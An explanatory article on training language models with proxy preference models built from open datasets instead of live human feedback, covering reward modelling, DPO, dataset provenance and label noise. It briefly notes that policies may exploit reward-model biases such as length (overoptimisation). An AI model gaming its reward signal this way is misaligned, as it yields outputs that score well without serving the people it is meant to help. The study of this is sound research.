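# Preference models trained on open datasets as substitutes for human feedback, and their limits

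## How preference feedback trains a language model, and the case for a stand-in

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two texts people would judge to be better. Developers use preference models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, then usually learns from examples of good answers. Its answers may still be misleading or unhelpful, so most developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred.

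Collecting human comparisons takes time and money. Developers who cannot pay for them throughout training can download comparisons that other groups collected earlier, train a preference model on those, and use it to judge new responses in place of people. A preference model used this way is a proxy preference model, or proxy. It replaces live feedback, meaning the judgements people give on the current model's own responses during training or use.

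### From one comparison to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of language models' answers. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person judging the answers preferred GPT-4's. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording that choice make up a preference pair.

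The label doesn't show whether the person chose GPT-4's answer for the name, the caution or the length. It also doesn't show whether the answer is good. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and that all of them may be wrong. Developers accept such limited information because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one or give an accurate absolute rating.

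To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors. To speed up the work, they had contractors rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of four yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The comparison dataset covered 33,000 training prompts, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

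The next step is to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt x and one response y and gives the response a numerical score r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next word, and adding a layer that outputs a single number. No contractor ever supplied such a number. The scores have to come out of the comparisons, and that takes an assumption about how scores and choices are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, in which the probability of preferring response a to response b is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

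P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose GPT-4's answer scores 1.2 and Flan-T5-XXL's scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person chooses GPT-4's answer is σ(1), or about 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a high score on its own doesn't show that a response is good.

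Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It minimises the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. For the pair above the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Had the person chosen the other answer, it would be −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the push on the scores would be nearly three times as strong.

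The Bradley-Terry model places all responses to a prompt on one scale. If a beats b with probability 0.73, and b beats c with probability 0.73, then a must beat c with probability 0.88, so the model cannot represent preferences in which c usually beats a. A pairwise preference model avoids this restriction by reading two responses together and outputting the probability that the first is preferred. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built one by fine-tuning a language model to answer "A" or "B", then dividing the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". They shuffled the order of the responses in training because such models can otherwise favour a response for its position.

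With a reward model in hand, developers turn to the policy, which is the language model they are training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The quantity to maximise is

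average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the policy's starting point, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from it. The divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β controls how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy under this objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. In a toy case where the two answers about South Africa are the only possible responses and each starts at one half, β = 1 gives GPT-4's answer a probability of 0.73. With β = 0.1, the odds in its favor rise to about 22,000 to one.

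Developers use a KL penalty because the reward model is an estimate, accurate only near the responses it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues included it to reduce overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising during training while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

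A reward model can also improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Meta also trained the policy on these highest-scoring responses, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. It used this method alone in the earlier rounds and later added PPO on top.

A learned model does much of the judging even when human annotators are available. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the responses. With live feedback, people judge the policy's new outputs between rounds of training, and developers refit the reward model to those judgments. A developer who relies on a proxy does not collect these new judgments.

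### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and turned it around. If that policy is the starting model reweighted by e^(r/β), then the reward must equal β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss becomes

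loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

A developer can minimise this loss on a file of preference pairs, without sampling from the policy during training. In the ideal case, this yields the same policy as the two-stage method. DPO made public preference datasets much easier to use. However, their pairs often come from a different model than the one being trained. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

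### Old responses and new ones

That mismatch affects every method that learns from a fixed dataset. One or more models produced the dataset's responses before training began, while on-policy responses are sampled from the current policy. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the dataset. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic run in which the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model averaged more than e^25, or about 70 billion.

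Companies with large budgets respond by collecting new labels. For *Llama 2*, Meta gathered more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, people compared responses from the latest model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy produces text unlike the reward model's training data. Anthropic followed a similar weekly schedule, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether fresh comparisons produced a better policy. They ran the training procedure twice with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each time. One dataset came mainly from early models. The other mixed equal parts of early responses, responses filtered by an early preference model, and responses from recently trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred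 the policy trained on the mixture.

Anthropic's experiment used both new responses and new human labels, so it cannot show which of them produced the result. A later experiment at Meta, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect of new responses. It used one off-the-shelf reward model to rank the responses in every DPO run on open-ended requests and varied only how often the policy generated new ones. The results were scored on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction-following by having a language model pick the better of two answers, with a correction for length.

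| Training | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% |
| DPO, responses generated once, before training | 53.2% |
| DPO, new responses every ten steps | 81.6% |
| DPO, new responses every step | 83.1% |

No person labelled anything during these runs. Training on fresh responses with machine labels was enough for a large gain, as scored by a machine judge. This is encouraging for developers without annotators, but responses grew longer as training went on, and Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have exploited the reward model's bias toward length.

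Preference training can help little when the responses come from another model. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of cross-lingual preference training, DPO on a model's own responses beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With a different model's responses and everything else fixed, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often flat or slightly negative.

The reason fresh responses help so much is less settled than the fact that they do. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer a proof for a simplified class of policies. To come within ε of the target policy, a learner that sees only the starting model's responses needs a number of labels that grows as 1/ε². An on-policy learner needs a number that grows only as log(1/ε), because each update moves the policy to a region where the next comparisons are more informative. Halving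 the error therefore quadruples the labels needed without fresh responses, but adds only a fixed number with them. The proof assumes a labeller whose choices follow the true preferences exactly, which a proxy can only approximate. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers found in experiments that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap on its own. They also found that offline training produced policies that were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones.

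### What fresh human labels cost

New responses need new labels, and many university groups and open-source projects cannot afford human ones. Lambert estimates that using human data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A smaller contract, at about 500,000 dollars, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early data. Vendors also give priority to large or famous customers and schedule some kinds of work weeks ahead. The buyer must have a working training pipeline ready, or the data becomes outdated. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the resulting data.

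*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the human labour for one preference pair costs about $1.30, based on figures from an earlier Anthropic data collection. A pair that language models both write and label costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. At the human rate, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for *Llama 2* would cost about $1.8 million in wages alone.

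Banerjee and colleagues then compared the two kinds of data at equal budgets. At every budget up to 1,000 dollars, the machine-labelled pairs produced policies at least as good as the human-labelled ones. On helpfulness, human data moved ahead only at 13,000 dollars, and only for two of the three models they trained. On summarisation it never did. A language model judged the policies, and the human pairs came from existing datasets, so the experiment did not test live feedback. The machine labels came from a prompted judge, a general language model instructed to compare responses but not trained on preference pairs for the task, so the experiment is good evidence about price but weaker evidence about proxies trained on open datasets.

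According to *The future of open human feedback* (2025), frontier laboratories collect most human feedback on conversations with language models and keep it private, so other groups have to buy their own labels. Dong and colleagues believe open-source groups usually cannot afford live human feedback, so they trained a proxy for it on public datasets and used the proxy to label their policy's new responses in every round.

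### The substitution argument

The full case for replacing people with a proxy has five premises.

1. Open datasets record human judgements. Somebody really did prefer the answer that named Ramaphosa.
2. A model trained on them predicts human judgements on new pairs. It has to rank answers to questions that appear nowhere in the dataset.
3. Its errors are small and unsystematic enough that training against it still gives people what they want. Scattered errors tend to cancel over many updates. A steady error, such as a bonus for any answer that recommends checking another source, gives the policy something to exploit.
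4. The people recorded can speak for the people affected. The raters' preferences have to be an acceptable guide to those of everyone who will live with the model's answers.
5. Live feedback would add only more labels of the same kind. If people were still there, they would supply further choices between pairs, and the proxy can already predict those.

The conclusion is that the model can replace people as the source of preferences.

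All five premises have to hold. Premises 1 and 2 mean that the proxy can predict what certain raters would say, but a good predictor may still be a poor target for optimisation, so premise 3 is also needed. If premise 4 is false, the policy would serve those raters well and other people badly. Premise 5 is needed because people might contribute something a label cannot record, such as an objection to both answers or a change of mind. Dong and colleagues do not defend the full argument. They describe their proxy as an approximation of human feedback and say the ideal would be labels from a representative group of people.

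A developer can also make the weaker claim that a proxy usefully supplements human judgement. This claim does not need premises 4 and 5, because people remain in the process. The developer can recruit raters whom the dataset left out, and those raters can raise matters that the proxy would miss. The claim also needs only weaker versions of premises 2 and 3. The proxy's labels must carry some information about what people prefer, and its errors must stay tolerable only until the next human check.

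Meta's use of open data for *Llama 2* fits this weaker claim. The team trained its first reward models on public datasets while its own labels were still arriving. It later kept the public data in the mixture because it saw no harm from it and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit. People continued to judge the newest responses throughout. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human-verified labels guide language models as they label a much larger set. A proxy that got one close pair in three wrong might still be worth a cent or two per label when people also provide or check labels, as in these two cases. If it were the only judge, it would pass its errors to the policy and nobody would be in a position to notice them.

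## What open preference datasets record

Whether an open preference dataset records human judgements, as the substitution argument assumes, depends on where its labels came from. The preference pairs look the same whatever the source. In some datasets, a person read two answers and picked one. In others, researchers inferred a ranking from votes that people had cast for their own reasons. In others still, an AI model supplied the labels and no person compared the answers.

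| Dataset | Released | Pairs | Who ordered them | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | 118,263 (helpfulness part) | Crowdworkers | Anthropic models of one family |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 | Three to five paid annotators per pair | 17 models popular in August 2024 |
| Chatbot Arena | From 2023 | About 55,000 and 100,000 in two releases | Visitors to a website | Many companies' models |
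| Stanford Human Preferences | By 2023 | About 385,000 | Reddit voters | Reddit users |
| LitBench | 2025 | 46,307 | Reddit voters | Reddit users |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 340,025 | GPT-4 | 17 models, GPT-4 among them |

### People comparing two answers

To build HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies. For the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, and the dataset records the other one as preferred. Anthropic gave them no strict definition of helpful or harmful. The crowdworkers marked their choice on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, but Lambert explains that reward-model training used only the side of the scale they chose, so the label doesn't show how strong the preference was.

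Nvidia directed its annotators much more closely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a form with six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, plus a seventh for pairs in which neither response was valid. Annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but could not use language models. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees and programming questions to people with software experience. The guidelines told programming annotators to check that code had enough comments and followed established style, so labels in that part of the dataset partly record Nvidia's idea of good code.

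The companies that supplied the annotators may also have affected the ratings. Annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those from Translated, who handled the languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to be decisive, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

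HelpSteer3 reports very high agreement between annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nvidia calculated this after cleaning the data. It deleted every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response, kept the three verdicts closest to each other on each remaining pair, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The 0.89 therefore describes agreement on the remaining pairs, not how often people agree about answers in general.

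Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gives voters no guidelines. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. It comes closer than the other datasets in the table to recording what people want when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. The votes show that they want, among other things, a chatbot that doesn't refuse their requests.

### Votes on Reddit

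Stanford Human Preferences contains pairs of Reddit comments on the same post, with readers' preferences inferred from votes. None of the contributors had agreed to compare two responses. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of Reddit stories, assembled in a similar way.

People cast these votes, but researchers infer the comparisons from them. A voter may have read only one of the two comments. A comment that appeared early has had longer to collect votes, and a funny comment may get more votes than a useful one. Researchers can correct for some of this, and Fein and colleagues describe their test set as debiased. People also wrote the responses, which therefore differ from those a policy produces. A developer who trains a proxy on Reddit votes has to assume that it will also work on machine-written text. Fein and colleagues tested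 this in a human study of their reward models' rankings on newly generated stories.

### Labels written by GPT-4

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* from 63,967 instructions collected from six public sources. They gave each instruction to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale. Users of the dataset turn the scores into preference pairs, often by pairing the highest-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one.

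GPT-4 was one of the models being graded, so it graded some of its own answers. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour its own writing and that of models trained to respond like it, and that OpenAI's terms of use can limit what companies do with its labels. HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 have permissive licences, and Nvidia replaced the earlier chatbot turns in HelpSteer3's conversations to keep out ChatGPT's text.

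It is hard to say whether a model trained on UltraFeedback can stand in for people at all, because GPT-4 rated the responses in the dataset. In one of two relevant tests by Cui and colleagues, three students judged 400 pairs as a win, a loss or a tie, so chance agreement would be 33%. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, at least as often as the students agreed with one another (54.7% to 58.1%). It matched the majority judgment in 68.6% of cases.

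In the other test, a reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted the preferred response in four datasets with human labels or votes. Cui and colleagues then added training data from three of those sources and repeated the test.

| Test pairs | GPT-4 labels only | With human data added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI summarisation | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 68.4% | 73.7% |
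| OpenAI WebGPT (no training data used) | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Adding the human data to GPT-4's labels helped on the sources the human data came from, but made almost no difference on the one unfamiliar source, WebGPT, a set of answers to questions researched on the web. This suggests that the human data mainly taught the model patterns specific to those datasets.

So a model trained on UltraFeedback can partly predict what people choose. But the evidence for this comes from the human labels in the tests, and UltraFeedback has no human labels. If GPT-4 consistently gave low ratings to something people like, the dataset would not reveal it, and the proxy would learn to rate it low too. On reasoning tasks, GPT-4 did judge differently from the students, giving the model under test fewer ties and more losses. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students'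 verdicts. Premise 1 is false for a proxy of this kind, and its developer must instead assume that GPT-4 judges enough like people for the purpose at hand.

Much of the open preference data did not originally come with human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million public pairs and used all the human-labeled ones in its early stages. Those stages used fewer than 1.1 million pairs in total, so at most about 3% of the collection originally had labels from people.

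### What the labels favour

Even when a person chose between the responses, the label doesn't record why. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for reasons by finding which differences between responses predict the label. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then described each difference using about four features out of 32. A language model read examples in which a feature was strong and named it, for example "uses emojis". The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen when length was held equal.

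The analysis covered seven datasets and excluded questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured about two thirds of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved. These are correlations, so they do not prove why annotators chose as they did, but a reward model also learns from correlations, whatever their cause.

The datasets record conflicting preferences. In Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect there, and the winning response was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A developer who pools these datasets trains the proxy on contradictory preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained one reward model on each of about 40 popular datasets and another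 on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single-dataset model, and contradictions between the datasets may help explain why.

In Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover diverse values, mentioning sustainability counted 34 points against a response. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A proxy could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers about the environment.

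A dataset also can't record preferences between options its annotators never saw. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, which differed mostly in tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with different values, and these differed in what they recommended. Annotators with identical views could therefore have produced quite different data in the two projects.

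### Noise, and who gets to call it noise

People also label some pairs wrongly. To test how well reward models tolerate such mistakes, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of pairs, using four datasets and four base models. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the reward model kept more than 90% of its best accuracy. The lowest share was 79%, for a model trained on HH-RLHF.

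Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time. If 30% of the labels are swapped, the dataset records that response as the winner in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases. The reward model still ranks it first, but under the Bradley-Terry model the gap between the two responses' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on the ranking, while reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. When Shen and colleagues added noise, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half. They moved fastest for HH-RLHF and Arena, which suggests that HH-RLHF in particular was noisier to begin with.

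Part of the reason may be that the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair came from the same family of models. They are often nearly alike, far more so than UltraFeedback's, and people agree less about similar responses. The tolerance that Shen and colleagues measured applies to random swaps, but Arena's votes against refusals all lean in the same direction, so more votes of the same kind would not cancel them. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The resulting reward model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

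Estimating how many labels are wrong requires a standard for the right label. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight highly ranked reward models as that standard and compared their preferences with HH-RLHF's labels.

| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Share of HH-RLHF |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| One to three | 18.7% |
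| Four to seven | 37.2% |
| All eight | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that more than a quarter of the dataset is of doubtful reliability. Their reasoning is circular, because the preference models they rely on typically learn from data such as UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. When these models reject a crowdworker's choice, they may only be reflecting GPT-4's preferences. Using eight models helps less than it seems to, because models with overlapping training data can share the same mistakes. A developer who deletes the disputed labels to clean a human dataset could instead make it match GPT-4's preferences more closely.

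Yeh and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by asking three people to judge 160 of the pairs again, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". The fewer reward models had agreed with the original label, the more often the new judges preferred the rejected response. Some labels were clearly mistakes. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the chosen response was to talk to the dog and let it say what it needed, while the rejected one suggested a bed and toys. Mislabelling of this sort explained 64% of the pairs where all eight models and most of the new judges disagreed with the label.

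Many of the harmlessness pairs contained two bad responses, and the original form made the crowdworker pick one anyway, a problem unrelated to carelessness. When the new judges disagreed among themselves, they had usually applied different criteria, used different thresholds, or faced a question of taste. The sample is too small to give an error rate for the whole dataset. It supports looking for mistakes among the 7% of labels that no reward model agreed with, but gives much less support for treating the full quarter as wrong.

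The same doubt applies to a later audit, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which checked five open datasets with a reward model called FsfairX. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat many of the remaining pairs as mislabeled. But in the tests reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, FsfairX picked the winner of human votes from Arena only 63% of the time, so its disagreement with a person's choice is not strong evidence that the choice is wrong.

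Their filtered mixture, built partly from FsfairX's scores, was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets and produced better policies on benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong, so the gains do not show that the filtered data is closer to what people prefer.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 cleaned 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a larger effort to correct preference data, with people involved in the process. Skywork AI collected its 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources whose licences allow redistribution. Over 99% of the pairs contain some machine-written text, and more than 95% are in English. The team removed duplicates and any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, since a reward model can score well on a test because it trained on the same material. A stricter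 check later found no real overlap.

Before any labelling, language models wrote notes on each pair in the first-stage pool. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging it. People corrected the notes and labels on a starting set of pairs. The first stage then repeated the following loop eight times and built up about a million pairs.

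1. The team trained a reward model on the pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on the pairs that people had verified.
2. For each verified pair, the software looked up similar unverified ones. If the reward model had chosen wrongly, it fetched eight. If the model had chosen correctly with probability p, it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a choice made with probability 0.6 brought in four new pairs and one made with 0.95 brought in one. New labels therefore went where the reward model was weak.
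3. For each new pair, the software found up to eight similar pairs with human-verified labels and put them in the prompt as examples. Several language models then judged the pair repeatedly, and the software combined their verdicts.
4. People verified more pairs, the new labels joined the two sets, and the loop began again.

The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained an additional reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. Where a label conflicted with the best reward model, language models could judge the pair again, guided by human-verified examples. About 26 million pairs remained. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of those they reversed. When the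 team used two older public reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the pairs kept. Each label cost between 10 and 70 cents.

That small share made a large difference to benchmark scores. In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-verified examples added 0.9 points over giving them none. Over eight rounds, training on the filtered data gave scores of 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without. When the team also reversed labels judged to be wrong, the scores were 83.0 and 74.5. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data did not improve on the starting model.

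Another experiment makes it less clear how much credit people deserve. The same annotators worked under three sets of conditions, and the team trained a reward model on the data from each.

| How people checked the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No checking (starting model) | 71.0 |
| With only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| With the machine-written notes as well | 72.1 |
| With the full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

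People working unaided added 0.4 points. Most of the gain came when they could look things up and consult the leading language models. The protocol required them to use a search engine for factual claims. "Human-verified" here means that a person made the final decision with AI help, following a guideline that an AI model had drafted.

Unaided people may have scored poorly partly because of what the benchmarks measure. The team notes that automatic methods or AI models produced most benchmark labels, and a person without tools will often miss an error in code or mathematics. The team also relabelled its human-verified pairs in several ways and counted how often each method reproduced the original label. On objective pairs, unaided people reproduced 81% of the labels and language models without human guidance 75%. People had a wider lead on subjective pairs, which are matters of taste, with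 76% against 63%. Language models guided by similar human-verified examples did best, with 93% on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, but they had an advantage because their examples came from the same set of labels they were trying to reproduce.

The cleaned dataset is also narrower than the raw one. Annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. For the rest, they applied the guideline rather than their own preferences, which the team acknowledges may miss what minorities prefer. The dataset therefore gives a proxy trained on it good evidence about which answer is correct or follows instructions, but much less about choices on which reasonable people differ.

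## Building the proxy and using it in place of annotators

In 2024 Dong and colleagues, at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, published a complete recipe for training a chatbot with a proxy in place of annotators. Open models of the same size have long since surpassed their scores, but the team released its data, models and code, so anyone can trace how human judgements reach the finished policy and where other influences come in.

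### What the proxy learned from

Dong and colleagues considered two mixtures of data. MIX1 contains HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences, UltraFeedback and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The larger MIX2 keeps the first three and adds seven datasets, many of them about mathematics, code or safety.

| Source of the labels in MIX2 | Datasets | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing or rating responses | HH-RLHF, HelpSteer, PKU-SafeRLHF | 179,401 | 21% |
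| Reddit votes | Stanford Human Preferences | 93,301 | 11% |
| GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 | UltraFeedback, UltraInteract, CodeUltraFeedback and three smaller sets | 576,263 | 68% |

Two thirds of the pairs have labels from OpenAI's models. UltraFeedback alone makes up 40%, partly because four answers to one instruction give up to six pairs, while an HH-RLHF conversation usually gives one. The source of the label matters less in UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, because the preferred response is a correct solution and the rejected one is incorrect. For most of the other machine-labelled pairs, premise 1 of the substitution argument fails, and the proxy learns GPT-4's preferences, which people may not share.

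The team deleted about a tenth of the original data, including conversations with empty turns and pairs whose two scores were close. They kept a Reddit pair only if the higher-scoring comment had more than twice the other's score. Labels for pairs with close scores are often noisy, so the remaining labels are probably more reliable. But the filtering also leaves the proxy fewer examples for learning to tell similar responses apart, and a policy's responses to the same prompt are often similar.

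### Two preference models from one dataset

The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, and trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise model, each with one pass over MIX2. The pairwise model's preference comes from the probabilities it gives to the answers "A" and "B". If "A" has probability 0.6 and "B" has 0.2, the estimated probability that the first response is preferred is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

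They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the response known to be better from each pair. Random guessing would score 50%. In the Chat Hard category, the worse response is easy to mistake for the better one.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a prompted judge | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Scalar reward model, Llama-2-13B, MIX1 | 96.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
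| Scalar reward model, Llama-3-8B, MIX2 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise model, Llama-3-8B, MIX2 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

Without training on preference pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse than chance on Chat Hard. Training raised its accuracy to only about 65%. Newer models do better. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The second and third rows of the table differ in both data and base model, so you can't tell from the table how much the extra data helped. Dong and colleagues credit both the data and the base model.

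The pairwise model's clearest advantage is in reasoning. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, found the same pattern with a much smaller base model, Gemma-2B. The pairwise model scored 80.7% on reasoning, compared with 74.2% for the scalar one. They had tuned the training settings mainly for the scalar model, so the comparison did not favour the pairwise one. They argue for pairwise models partly because human preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. RewardBench tests only one pair at a time, so it can't show whether such cycles explain the difference. The pairwise model may instead benefit from processing both solutions together.

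Dong and colleagues nevertheless used the scalar model to train the policy, because it needs only eight evaluations to rank eight responses, while comparing every pair would take 28. They also wanted to subtract a penalty for length, which is easier with a score. Outside reasoning, the scalar and pairwise models were about equally accurate.

### Three rounds without annotators

The policy started as Llama-3-8B, the base model without Meta's chat training. The team fine-tuned it on open instruction data and then repeated the following steps three times.

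1. Take 20,000 prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each from the current policy, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A higher temperature makes the sampling more random.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair, and drop the prompt if the two are identical.
5. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and run DPO on the whole collection, with the fine-tuned starting model as π_ref and β = 0.1.
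6. Use the resulting policy to write the responses in the next round.

The collection of pairs starts empty, so DPO uses no pairs labelled by people. At this stage, human preferences affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

The paper reports eight responses per prompt in one place and 16 in another. A person would need about ten comparisons to find the best and worst of eight. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, labelling all 60,000 prompts this way would cost about $780,000. Ranking several responses at once would be cheaper, but still far more than most university groups could afford.

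A policy that trains only on its most likely responses learns little about alternatives, so choosing the extremes also helps by giving it two responses that differ. But they should not be so unusual that the policy would hardly ever write them. Keeping the best of n samples meets both needs, because the resulting distribution's KL divergence from the policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is a modest 1.2 or so for eight samples.

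### What the policy gained

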